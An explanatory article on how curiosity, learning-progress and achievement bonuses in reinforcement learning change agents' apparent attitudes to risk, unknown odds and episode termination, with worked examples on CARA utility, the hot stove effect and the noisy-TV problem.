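# How curiosity, learning-progress and achievement rewards shape an agent's attitude to risk and difficulty

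## What intrinsic rewards are, and what it means for an agent to like or avoid risk

An intrinsic reward is one that a learning program earns for something about its own learning, such as encountering an unfamiliar situation or getting better at a skill. Designers add it to the reward for the task itself, often because that reward comes too rarely for the program to learn from. The program then learns to maximise the sum of the two, which can change which gambles it takes, how it responds to unknown odds, and whether it chooses easy or hard tasks.

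### Rewards and bonuses

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program, or agent, observes its surroundings, acts, and gets back a new observation and a number, the reward. Its rule for choosing actions is its policy. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, which is the average, over everything chance might do, of the discounted sum of future rewards:

E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

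The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates it with a short row of cells and a reward of 1 at one end. With γ = 0, the agent values only the step that reaches the goal. With γ = 1, it values every cell equally because it can always reach the goal eventually, so it has no reason to take the shortest path. With γ = 0.9, it takes the shortest path.

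An extrinsic reward is the reward for the task itself (points, money, a correct answer). An intrinsic reward, or bonus, comes from novelty or from the agent's own learning or success. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022), in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, take the distinction from psychology, where a student who does mathematics homework out of interest is intrinsically motivated and one who does it for the grade is not. They add that an extrinsic reward is a fixed function of what happens in the environment, while an intrinsic reward depends on what the agent has already experienced. This second difference matters more for engineering. A room that gives the agent a novelty bonus on the first visit may give it almost nothing on the fiftieth.

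The usual recipe is a weighted sum. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, write it as

total reward = extrinsic reward + β × intrinsic reward,

where the designer picks the weight β. The motive is usually sparse reward. If an agent gets its only reward at the exit of a maze, random wandering teaches it next to nothing until it stumbles on the exit, and a bonus for new corridors gives it something to learn from in the meantime. Some designs go further and drop the extrinsic reward altogether, as *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) points out. Usage also varies between fields. *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* (2026), a review of theories of natural behaviour, reserves "intrinsic" for rewards that depend explicitly on the agent's own policy, which is narrower than what most engineers mean by it.

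Designers have long used reward shaping, which means adding extra reward for states they believe to be good, but this can teach an agent the wrong behavior. In Murphy's example, a soccer-playing agent that gets a little reward for touching the ball may learn to touch it over and over instead of trying to win. One form of shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. It gives every state s a score Φ(s) for how promising the state looks, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward whenever the agent moves from s to s′. Over a whole run the terms cancel, leaving a constant that depends only on where the agent started. (For runs that end, the score at the end must be zero.) Intrinsic rewards do not generally have this form, so they can change the best policy, including its choices between safe and risky options.

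Three kinds of bonus matter most for that question.

- An agent earns a **curiosity reward** for novelty, surprise or information gained, for instance when it enters an unfamiliar state or when its prediction of the next observation turns out wrong. The reward normally shrinks as the situation becomes familiar, provided the situation is one the agent can learn to predict.
- An agent earns a **learning-progress reward** for a change over time: its competence has gone up, or its prediction error has come down. A task it has already mastered earns it nothing, and neither should one it cannot learn.
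- An agent earns an **achievement reward** for reaching a goal. Many designs make the reward larger when success was less likely, so that a hard goal is worth more than an easy one.

### Known odds, unknown odds and hard tasks

People use "risky" for a bet at known odds, a bet at unknown odds, and a task they will probably fail. An agent can be drawn to one of these and indifferent to the others, so this section starts with what is uncertain in each.

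An agent can face two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the world, which remains however much data the agent collects. Even after watching many tosses of a fair coin, the agent has no better than a 50% chance of predicting the next one. Epistemic uncertainty is the agent's own ignorance, which more data can remove. If the agent doesn't know what is in a closed box, for example, it can find out by looking inside. Many situations involve both kinds. An agent can learn the bias of a bent coin by tossing it many times, but it still can't know the result of the next toss in advance.

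A gamble with stated odds, such as a 50% chance of $100, contains only aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance. Economists speak of ambiguity when the chooser does not know the odds. Suppose an agent earns $10 each time it correctly guesses the colour of a ball drawn from an urn. A mixed urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. A one-colour urn holds 100 balls that are all red or all black, and the agent has no idea which. For a single draw, the agent expects $5 from either urn. For two draws, with the ball put back in between, it expects $10 from the mixed urn and $15 from the one-colour urn, because the first draw reveals the colour of every ball. So an agent may prefer unknown odds because learning them is useful later, even if its reward includes no bonus for curiosity.

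Difficulty is distinct from risk and ambiguity, and it depends on both the agent and the task. The success rate p is the chance that this agent succeeds at this task now, so a low p means a hard task. A level that one agent clears one time in five may be trivial for another, or for the same agent after a week's training. An agent might know that its p is 0.2, in which case there is no ambiguity. The task still differs from a lottery ticket with a 20% chance of winning, because practice can raise p but not the ticket's odds. A preference for hard tasks is therefore weak evidence of a preference for gambles.

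### Putting a number on an attitude to risk

For gambles with known odds, the standard economic measure of an agent's attitude to risk is the risk premium, which is the gamble's expected value minus its certainty equivalent. The certainty equivalent is the sure amount that the agent finds exactly as good as the gamble. *The Theory of Risk Aversion* (HET Website) explains the premium as the most that an agent would give up to be rid of the risk. The economist John Pratt worked out the theory in 1964, and in *Risk aversion in the small and in the large*, a reprint, Pratt (2013) also calls the premium an insurance premium. The premium is positive for a risk-averse agent, negative for a risk-seeking agent, and zero for a risk-neutral agent, which cares only about the expected value.

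Expected utility theory derives these attitudes from the shape of the agent's utility curve. The agent assigns a utility u(x) to each amount x and picks the option with the highest average utility. If the curve is a straight line, the agent is risk-neutral. If it flattens as x grows (a concave curve), the agent is risk-averse, because the second $100 adds less utility than the first. If it steepens, the agent is risk-seeking. Koenig (2012), in *Existence and Finiteness Conditions for Risk-Sensitive Planning*, calls risk-averse people "insurance holders" and risk-seeking people "lottery players".

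The most convenient concave curve for this purpose has constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA:

u(x) = −exp(−ax)

The coefficient a is greater than zero, and a larger a means more aversion. Solving for the sure amount with the same utility as a gamble X gives

CE(X) = −(1/a) ln E[exp(−aX)].

*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026), which trains language models towards this kind of aversion, gives an example where a = 0.01 per dollar and the gamble is a 50% chance of $100, otherwise nothing. The average of exp(−0.01X) is 0.5 × e⁻¹ + 0.5 × 1, or about 0.684. The certainty equivalent is then −100 × ln(0.684), or about $38. The expected value is $50, so the risk premium is about $12. This agent would take the gamble over a sure $37 but not over a sure $39.

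The same coefficient produces very different behaviour at different stakes, as the formula shows when only the prize changes:

| 50% chance of | Expected value | Certainty equivalent | Risk premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $5 | $4.88 | $0.12 |
| $100 | $50 | $38 | $12 |
| $1,000 | $500 | $69 | $431 |

For small gambles the premium is about a/2 times the variance, an instance of the local approximation that *Neilson's Weak vs. Strong Loss Aversion* (2026) sets out. For large gambles that rule fails, and a 50% chance of winning a prize is never worth more than about $69, however large the prize. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) gives the example of an agent with a tiny a, 0.000001 per dollar, which is roughly indifferent between a sure $1,000 and a 50% chance of $2,001. It would look risk-neutral in a test with small sums, though it is very averse when millions are at stake.

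The "constant" in the name refers to wealth. Adding $5,000 to every outcome raises the certainty equivalent by exactly $5,000, so the agent makes the same choices rich or poor. This helps when training or testing an agent, because the right answer does not depend on what the agent believes it already owns. The value of a does depend on the unit of money, as *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) notes, and it is easy to get this wrong. A coefficient of 0.01 for amounts in dollars becomes 0.0001 for amounts in cents. Someone who enters amounts in cents but leaves a at 0.01 will conclude that a 50% chance of $100 is worth 69 cents.

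### Neutral about reward, and about nothing else in particular

Standard reinforcement learning maximises expected return, which ignores how widely returns vary. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, compare a policy that reliably earns 5 units of reward with one that earns 11 half the time and otherwise nothing. Many people would prefer the steady 5, but a standard agent chooses the gamble because its expected reward is 5.5. **An agent that maximises expected return is risk-neutral about its total reward, whatever that reward consists of.** It appears to seek or avoid risk only when someone measures the outcomes of its choices on another scale, such as points, money or survival.

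Suppose an agent can choose between a sure 55 points and a coin toss that gives 100 points or nothing. On points alone it should take the 55, since the toss averages 50. If the agent also gets a curiosity bonus worth 10 points for watching the toss, however it lands, the toss averages 60 in total reward and the agent takes it. On the points scale, its certainty equivalent for the toss is 60 and its risk premium is −10, so it looks risk-seeking. But the agent chose the toss because of the bonus and has no preference for more variable outcomes. If the same bonus came with the sure option instead, the agent would look cautious.

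Money works the same way. The CARA agent that values a 50% chance of $100 at $38 is perfectly neutral about the quantity −exp(−0.01x), whose average it maximises. It is averse only in dollars. So for a single payoff at the end of a task, a designer can produce caution about money by making the reward a concave function of the money. Over long tasks this mostly fails. Skalse and Abate prove that, for discount factors of 0.5 or more, no ordinary step-by-step reward can turn the total return into a bent version of itself across all possible histories. Stretching and shifting it is all that such a reward can do. (They allow exceptions in special environments, such as ones that branch like a tree.)

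The alternative is to change the objective and leave the reward alone. *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (Thoppe, Naskar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a safe action earns 0 and a risky one earns 1, but the risky action has a 1% chance each time of leading to a state where the reward is −10 per step forever. At a discount factor of 0.9, a standard agent values the risky action at 0.917 and the safe one at 0.826, so it takes the risk. An agent trained on an exponential-utility objective values the risky action at about −47.6 and the safe one at 0. This agent really is risk-averse on the scale of reward, but training it requires a purpose-built algorithm, which the great majority of agents with intrinsic rewards do not use.

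Survival is the least obvious scale, because the designer may never have written it into the reward. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, study agents that must stop once a budget runs out. In their example, an AI assistant collects points of user satisfaction, and the user leaves when the total reaches zero. A moderate answer earns 10 points with 90% probability and loses 20 otherwise, an average of 7. A very detailed answer earns 10 with 95% probability and loses 100 otherwise, an average of 4.5. With one round left and 10 points in hand, the assistant cannot lose more than 10, so the averages become 8 for the moderate answer and 9 for the detailed one. It therefore picks the detailed answer, despite the larger potential loss. With more than 50 points, it would switch back to the moderate answer. When many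 rounds remain, the agent also has a reason to avoid risk, since stopping means losing every later reward. Jarne Ornia and colleagues define "risk-averse" and "risk-seeking" by survival and by attention to good outcomes only, so their labels do not translate directly into risk premiums.

Intrinsic rewards can also produce caution this way. *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* describes agents whose only reward is the variety of their possible future actions and states. They avoid lethal states even without a penalty for dying, because a dead agent has no future actions or states to vary.

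All of this concerns the objective, and real agents only approximate the policy that maximises it. A partly trained agent may avoid a gamble because its estimate of the odds is wrong, or take one by accident while exploring. The neutral benchmark gives a prediction to compare with the agent's actual behaviour.

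## Working out the attitude a reward implies before training

An agent that maximises expected return is risk-neutral about its total reward, so a designer can predict many of its choices by hand, by adding up the reward the agent can expect from each option and comparing the totals. This gives the best policy for that reward. Learning can lead an agent to a different policy, and some of these departures are also predictable.

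### Adding the bonus to the reward

The total reward is r + cb, where r is the extrinsic reward, b is the bonus and c is the weight on the bonus. (The previous section called this weight β, but the papers below use β for something else.) The agent takes a gamble over a sure thing when the gamble has the higher mean total reward. So **the agent will give up extrinsic reward only up to c times the difference in mean bonus**.

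Suppose the sure thing gives a reward of 1.0, and the gamble gives 1.8 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 0.9. With no bonus, the agent takes the sure thing. If the gamble also brings a novelty bonus of 0.2, with c = 1, it is worth 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1, and the agent takes it. The agent's risk premium in extrinsic reward is then −0.2, the negative of the bonus.

Novelty bonuses usually fade. If this one equals 0.2 divided by the square root of the visit count, the gamble is worth 1.10 on the first visit, 1.04 on the second, 1.02 on the third and exactly 1.00 on the fourth, where the agent is indifferent. From the fifth visit on, it takes the sure thing. In general, if the gamble is worse by d on average and the bonus starts at k, indifference comes at visit number

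n = (ck/d)².

Because of the square, doubling c moves the point of indifference from the fourth visit to the sixteenth. With the original c, shrinking the gap d from 0.1 to 0.01 moves it to the four-hundredth visit, and by then the agent has given up about 4 units of extrinsic reward, ten times as much as with the larger gap. The agent can therefore lose more extrinsic reward in total on a slightly bad gamble than on a clearly bad one.

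The sure thing may be new as well. If both options start with a bonus of 0.2 that fades in the same way, the agent at first compares 1.2 for the sure thing with 1.1 for the gamble. It takes the sure thing three times, is indifferent on the fourth choice, and then tries the gamble. Someone who watched only the first three choices would call this agent cautious.

The calculation uses the mean bonus, so it also matters which outcomes bring the bonus. A bonus of 0.2 that comes only with a win adds 0.1 on average, which makes this gamble worth the same as the sure thing. Shaping terms that leave the best policy unchanged drop out of the sum.

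### When a bonus amounts to a curved utility

The bonus of 0.2 takes no account of how widely the gamble's outcomes vary, whereas a curved utility does. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2019), in *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, use the exponential utility

U(x) = (1/β) exp(βx).

With β = −a, it gives the same choices as the CARA utility of the previous section, so a negative β means risk aversion and a positive β means risk-seeking. If the agent's belief about the outcome is a normal distribution, the variance rule that was only approximate for small gambles becomes exact:

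CE = mean + (β/2) × variance.

For normally distributed outcomes, giving a risk-neutral agent a bonus of β/2 times the variance leads to the same choices as curving its utility function. For example, if the variance is 1 and β is 0.4, the bonus is 0.2.

Delétang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents with a learning rule designed to estimate this certainty equivalent. The agents had to cross a small grid to reach a reward while a strong wind pushed them off course, and they lost a point for each step in water. Agents with β below zero took a longer route far from the water, while those with β above zero took the shortest route, right beside it. The risk-neutral agent took a route between these two and earned the highest average return. The most risk-averse agent sometimes never reached the reward.

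A fixed bonus behaves differently. The table compares a fixed bonus of 0.2 and an exponential utility with β = 0.51, which gives the same answer for the original gamble.

| 50% chance of | Mean | Certainty equivalent, fixed bonus of 0.2 | Certainty equivalent, β = 0.51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| 1.8 | 0.9 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 18 | 9 | 9.2 | 16.6 |

The two agents are indistinguishable on the middle gamble but differ greatly on the others. In the top row, the agent with the fixed bonus would turn down a sure 0.28 for a gamble whose largest prize is 0.18. No utility curve that rises with reward can produce that choice, so an agent that makes it is getting something besides the prize.

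### Seeking unknown odds without liking coin tosses

The variance in the formula can come from chance or from the agent's ignorance, and a designer can make the agent respond to only one of them. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis give the agent a set of possible models of its environment, with a probability for each. They first average the return within each model, and only then apply the utility:

CE = (1/β) ln Σ P(model) × exp(β × expected return under that model).

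Coin tosses disappear in the first averaging. What remains is the agent's uncertainty about which model is true.

For example, suppose the agent can win $10 by guessing the colour of a single ball drawn from one of the previous section's two urns, and β is 0.1 per dollar. The agent has only one model of the mixed urn, with an expected return of $5, so the certainty equivalent is $5 whatever β is. It has two equally likely models of the one-colour urn, all red and all black. If it guesses red, it expects $10 under one model and nothing under the other, so the certainty equivalent is 10 × ln(0.5e + 0.5), or about $6.20. The agent therefore prefers the one-colour urn, although both urns give it an even chance of $10 and there is no second draw in which to use what it learns. With β = −0.1, the one-colour urn would be worth only $3.80, and the agent would avoid it while staying neutral about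 fair coins. If the utility applied to the return itself, both urns would be worth the same to the agent.

Other designs also separate the attitude to chance from the attitude to ignorance. *SENTINEL* (2021) combines a risk measure for chance with another for ignorance, and the two can differ. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (Grau-Moya, Delétang et al., 2022) describes an agent that holds several rival beliefs and values each option by the most pessimistic of them. When this agent chooses between boxes of coloured marbles, and the colour of a randomly drawn marble sets the payoff, it avoids a box in which some colours have unknown payoffs. But it is indifferent between a sure zero and a box whose known payoffs average zero.

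In all of these designs, an attitude to ignorance is temporary, because the ignorance shrinks as the agent learns. Once Eriksson and Dimitrakakis's agent is sure of the true model, its best policy is the neutral one. Before then, its attitude can have a large or small effect. In their gridworld test, averaged over about 100 runs, risk-seeking agents explored too much and earned less reward than neutral ones, while risk-averse agents behaved almost exactly like neutral ones. The sign and size of β predict the best policy, but training does not always find it. In a second test, on pricing a financial option, the agent with β = −0.001 was overly cautious, while agents with β = −0.01 and −0.1, which should have been even more cautious according to the formula, behaved much like an ordinary agent.

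O'Donoghue (2023), in *Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization*, uses the same idea to make agents explore. A positive β puts the certainty equivalent above the mean. *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (2018) calls this optimistic, and it leads the agent to try what it does not yet know. O'Donoghue writes τ for 1/β, so the formula for a normal distribution becomes the mean plus σ²/2τ. His algorithm adds σ²/2τ to the reward at every step, where σ² measures the agent's uncertainty about that state and action. In his experiments, σ² is the disagreement among ten predictors of the reward. With enough data, all ten converge on the average payout of a fair coin, so the bonus for tossing it vanishes even though each toss is still unpredictable.

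O'Donoghue's analysis assumes that σ² falls in inverse proportion to the number of visits, so for a fixed τ the agent's appetite for risk fades faster than under a square-root rule. A bonus that starts at 0.2 drops to 0.1 on the second visit instead of the fourth. But the algorithm keeps adjusting τ during training to make the agent no more optimistic than it needs to be, so a designer who wants to know how risk-seeking the agent is at a given moment has to record τ.

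The main test was DeepSea, a square grid in which the agent drops one row per step and moves left or right. It reaches the reward, in the far corner, only if it moves right every time. Within 100,000 episodes, an agent without a bonus could not solve grids deeper than about 14 rows. One with a plain bonus proportional to σ managed about 50 rows, and O'Donoghue's agent managed 100 without an obvious decline. His agent also gets a reward for keeping its choices varied, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the bonus's shape. On 57 Atari games, a version of his agent that also learned from stored experience reached the comparison agent's best median score in about 1.8 times fewer frames.

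### Pricing the end of an episode

An agent stops collecting reward when its episode ends. An option that might end the episode therefore carries an expected loss that its immediate reward doesn't include, equal to the chance of ending times the value of everything that would have followed.

Take an agent that earns a bonus of 0.1 at every step, with a discount factor of 0.99. The stream is worth 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10, so a 5% chance of ending it costs 0.5. If the gamble from the first example carried that chance, its value would fall from 1.1 to 0.6, and the agent would go back to the sure 1.0. In fact a 1% chance of ending would be enough to cancel the gamble's advantage of 0.1. **The same bonus can make an agent bold about unfamiliar gambles and timid about anything that might stop the game.**

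This loss depends heavily on the discount factor and on whether the bonus lasts. The table gives the loss from a 5% chance of ending the episode, for a steady bonus of 0.1 per step and for one that starts at 0.1 and shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of steps.

| Discount factor | Value of steady bonus | Cost of a 5% risk | Value of fading bonus | Cost of a 5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
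| 0.9 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 0.50 | 1.6 | 0.08 |
| 0.999 | 100 | 5.00 | 5.5 | 0.27 |

If the bonus is steady, raising the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 to help an agent plan ahead also makes it ten times as averse to endings. The stream should include future extrinsic reward too, which can make its total value negative. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that receives a penalty of 0.1 per step and no other reward has a future worth −10, so a 5% chance of ending is a benefit of 0.5.

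All this assumes that the return stops at the end of an episode. Designers can instead let the bonus part of the return continue into the next episode, as in the game-over experiment with random network distillation, a novelty bonus covered in the next section. The agent then loses little or no bonus when an episode ends.

### The caution that learning adds

So far the agent has known the average payoff of each option. A learning agent has to estimate it, and the way it collects data tends to make risky options look worse than they are, which is known as the hot stove effect. The agent stops choosing an option that does badly at first, so it never finds out when those early results were just bad luck. Overestimates get corrected because the agent keeps choosing options that do well at first and collects more data on them.

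*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that an agent can come to underestimate an option just by sampling it less after poor results, even if it never avoids the option completely. In the paper's example, payoffs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The learner takes two samples, then ten more if their average is positive and one more otherwise. A first average of +1 shrinks, in expectation, to 1/6, because the ten new samples outweigh the first two, while a first average of −1 shrinks only to −2/3. Over many learners, the final estimate averages −0.141 instead of 0, and 58.7% of learners end up below zero.

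The bias grows in proportion to the standard deviation (when the standard deviation is 5, the average estimate is −0.705), so the learner underestimates a variable option more than a steady one and looks risk-averse. More data removes the bias in the long run, but better statistics remove only part of it. Denrell proves that Bayesian learners, who weigh their evidence correctly, are right on average, but that most of them still underestimate the option when payoffs are normally distributed. *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference* (2026) describes the same downward bias in data from bandit algorithms, which choose repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs.

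The effect can be extreme. *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms* (Haupt and Narayanan, 2022) studies ε-greedy, a standard algorithm that usually picks the option with the best average reward so far but occasionally chooses at random. One option always gives a reward of 0, and the other gives 1 or −1 with equal probability. Nothing in the algorithm refers to risk, yet if the random choices slowly become rarer, the probability that it picks the safe option approaches 1. In simulations where neither option is completely safe, the risk aversion is weaker but remains. It can also last a long time when the risky option is better on average.

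A bonus can cancel this caution. Haupt and Narayanan add a term to each option's estimate that is larger the less often the algorithm has tried it, much like the novelty bonus in the first example. They prove that a large enough term restores neutrality, and in their simulations a very small one does not. Their other remedy gives extra weight to payoffs from choices that were unlikely at the time. Dividing each payoff by the square root of the choice's probability makes the algorithm neutral between two options if it explores enough. Dividing by the probability itself removes the bias from the estimates, but in simulation it makes the algorithm risk-seeking. So an agent that looks neutral in a test may do so only because a bonus and a learning bias of about equal size cancel out, and changing either one would make it stop being neutral.

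Language models can also fail to learn a better option because they rarely try it. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained small models from scratch on simple text puzzles. A key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer works. After two failures with the key, the hammer is more likely to work. When the training games used the hammer at that point in 1 of 23 decisions, 9 out of 10 reinforcement-learning runs that used small groups of attempts learned to switch. When the games used it in at most 1 of 232 decisions, none of 90 runs did, and training cut the already small probability that the models gave the hammer by a quarter to a half. The models seldom tried the hammer because it was rare in the training games, not because of early bad luck, but either cause can leave an agent with too few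 attempts to learn that an option is better. With four to eight times the training budget, 15 of 20 runs learned to switch even when the hammer appeared in only 1 of 232 decisions.

These biases may also explain a small discrepancy in the work of Delétang and colleagues. They meta-trained agents with memory on thousands of short bandit problems, so that the agents learned how to learn within each problem. Each problem lasted 20 rounds and offered a choice between a fixed payoff and a variable one. Grau-Moya and colleagues explain that, in theory, meta-training for expected return produces an agent that is neutral to both risk and ambiguity. In the final round, however, the agent with β = 0 slightly preferred the fixed payoff. Delétang and colleagues believe that noisy exploration during training caused this. The hot stove effect could produce the same pattern, since an agent that had bad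 luck with the variable option early on would have abandoned it long before round 20. The experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations. Either way, a slight aversion in a trained agent is weak evidence that its reward caused it.

### Budgets that can run out

A resource limit caps an agent's losses, but reaching the limit also ends the agent's chance to earn more reward. Jarne Ornia and colleagues, whose AI assistant appeared in the previous section, split the value of an action into two parts to match. The capped immediate reward favours gambles, and the value of surviving to act again favours caution.

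Because of the cap, increasing the penalty for a disaster has no effect once the penalty exceeds the points an agent has left. An agent with 10 points left loses 10 whether the penalty is 100 or 1,000. Jarne Ornia and colleagues conclude that the designer has to reward the alternatives instead, which works only if some alternative never leads to the disaster.

Language models also played a small version, in which the player starts with $1. A silver coin always pays $1, and a gold coin wins or loses $10 with equal probability. The game stops when the money runs out. With three rounds, starting with gold gives an expected final wealth of $6.88, against $6.50 for starting with silver. With ten rounds, silver is the better start. Three reasoning models from 2025 (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose gold in the short game and silver in the long one. Two models without extended reasoning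 chose silver both times. When prompted for a fast, intuitive answer to the short game, the reasoning models also switched to silver.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues used a handful of prompts and offer the result only as a qualitative illustration. The prompts also told the models to maximise expected returns, so the test measures a model's ability to work out the best plan more than its preferences. But it shows that a model with one stated goal can look bold or cautious depending on how long it reasons, so anyone who tests such models should hold reasoning length constant.

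### A checklist

1. Choose the scale for measuring risk (points, money, survival) and work out each option's mean extrinsic reward.
2. Add c times each option's mean bonus, including the bonus on the safe option. Repeat this for later visits to find where the preference flips.
3. Check whether the bonus grows with the spread of outcomes, and if so whether the spread comes from chance or from the agent's ignorance.
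4. For each option, multiply the chance of ending the episode by the value of all later reward and bonus, and subtract the result.
5. If the agent has a budget, cap its losses there and redo the sums for few and for many remaining rounds.
6. Train or simulate the same learner with c = 0. Any caution that remains comes from the task or from learning, and not from the bonus.

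## Curiosity rewards and uncertain or dangerous situations

Depending on the formula for its curiosity bonus, an agent may keep returning to a coin toss because it can never predict the result, or ignore the toss because it learns nothing from it. The formula also affects how often the agent goes back to places that can kill it.

### Four formulas for curiosity

The simplest bonus gives the agent 1/n or 1/√n on its nth visit to a state. Counting visits works in a small grid, but in a video game the agent rarely sees exactly the same screen twice. So designers use pseudo-counts, which estimate how familiar a new screen is from how often the agent has seen similar ones.

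A prediction-error bonus requires a model that predicts the next observation from the current one and the agent's action. The agent earns the squared error of the prediction,

‖f(x, a) − φ(x′)‖²,

where x is the current observation, a is the action and x′ is the next observation. The function φ reduces an observation to a shorter list of numbers, and f is the model's prediction of that list. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents on this bonus alone in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari video games. Although the agents got no reward for points, they outscored random play in 70% to 75% of the Atari games, depending on the choice of φ. *CDE* (2025) applies a similar idea to language models, which earn a bonus for answers to which they gave a low probability.

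Random network distillation, or RND, comes from Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*. The designer creates a neural network f with random weights and freezes it. A second network f̂ learns to reproduce the output of the frozen one on whatever the agent observes, and the agent earns the squared difference:

‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The second network has trained on familiar screens, so its error is small on those and larger on unfamiliar ones. The agent only has to predict a fixed function of the current screen, not the future.

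Information gain measures how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs. The agent gives each possible model m of its environment a probability q(m), which it revises to p(m) after the observation. It then earns

Σ p(m) log₂ [p(m)/q(m)],

which is a number of bits.

The mixed urn and the one-colour urn from earlier show how far these formulas can diverge. Score a red ball as 1 and a black ball as 0, and let the agent draw repeatedly, putting the ball back each time. For the mixed urn, the best prediction is always 0.5, so the squared error is 0.25 on every draw. For the one-colour urn, it is 0.25 on the first draw and zero from then on. Over many draws, an agent with a prediction-error bonus therefore earns more from the mixed urn. An agent with an information-gain bonus earns one bit from the first draw of the one-colour urn and nothing from the mixed urn, ever. **Prediction error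 can draw an agent to known odds, and information gain draws it to unknown ones.**

| Bonus | Fair coin toss | Something the agent can learn | Dangerous state it rarely visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit count | Fades as both results become familiar | Fades with visits, whether or not the agent learns anything | Stays high while visits are rare |
| Prediction error | Never fades | Fades as the model improves | Fades as the model improves, except for any randomness |
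| RND | Fades as both results become familiar | Fades as the observations become familiar | Stays high while visits are rare |
| Information gain | Zero if the agent knows the coin is fair | Fades as the agent learns | Positive only while the agent has something to learn there |

None of the formulas contains a term for danger, so an agent with one of these bonuses avoids a deadly place only if it would lose later reward by dying.

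A count bonus does respond a little to chance. If the screen shows the result of each toss, heads and tails are two states, and the agent visits each half as often as it would visit a single state. With a bonus of 1/√n for the nth visit to a state, an agent that watches 100 tosses earns about 25.5 if heads and tails come up equally often, compared with about 18.6 for watching a blank screen 100 times.

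### Why prediction error rewards randomness

Let s′ be the next observation, m its true average and ŝ the model's prediction. The error s′ − ŝ is the sum of s′ − m, which is chance, and m − ŝ, which is the model's mistake. Squaring the sum and taking the average gives

E[(s′ − ŝ)²] = Var(s′) + (m − ŝ)²,

because the cross term averages to zero. Training can shrink the model's mistake but cannot touch the variance. Suppose a model predicts 0.8 for a fair coin scored 1 or 0. Its expected squared error is 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34. With more data the error falls to 0.25 and stays there, and the agent goes on earning 0.25 per toss.

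Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, split the model's mistake further, into bias and variance. Variance here means how much the model's predictions differ across sets of training data, not the randomness of the world. The researchers argue that a curious agent should seek out both bias and variance, since more experience reduces them. But some of the mistake may never go away. Burda and colleagues point out in the RND paper that the model may lack necessary information, be too simple for the environment, or fail to train properly. To the agent, an event that its model cannot learn looks the same as a random one. RND avoids most of these problems because its target has no randomness and the designer can choose a second network that can match it.

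### A television in a maze and a doorway in a video game

Researchers call this weakness the noisy-TV problem, after a thought experiment in which a television showing static holds a curious agent's attention forever. Burda and colleagues tested it in their large-scale study, using a simulated 3D maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and earned a reward of 1 for reaching it. It never found the goal without a bonus, but with a prediction-error bonus it usually learned to reach the goal every time. The researchers then added a television to the maze and gave the agent an action that switched the television to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently after long training.

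The television was artificial, and Burda and colleagues had not noticed the problem in their ordinary games. It did turn up in the RND experiments on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player must cross many hazardous rooms to collect a few widely spaced rewards. The researchers used "sticky actions", meaning that the game sometimes ignores the agent's choice and repeats its previous action. An agent at the edge of a room therefore can't predict whether its next step will take it into the neighbouring room. The agent with the prediction-error bonus ended up going back and forth between two rooms, a crossing its model could never predict.

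Burda and colleagues kept the rest of the training setup the same and changed only what the network had to predict. The final average scores were:

| Game | No bonus | Prediction error | RND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 |
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 |

The prediction-error bonus performed worse than no bonus in Montezuma's Revenge but nearly as well as RND in Venture, so the harm depends on whether the game contains something unpredictable that the agent can easily repeat. As in the earlier coin-toss example, the agent in the doorway was collecting a bonus, which is not evidence that it prefers to gamble with points.

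In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) work out the best policies exactly for a small example, so poor training cannot explain such behaviour there. A machine has an alarm that will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. The agent gives "never" a probability of one half. At the start, it makes an irrevocable choice. It can inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but switches off a display, or it can play with the display, which keeps showing random digits and colours with probabilities the agent already knows.

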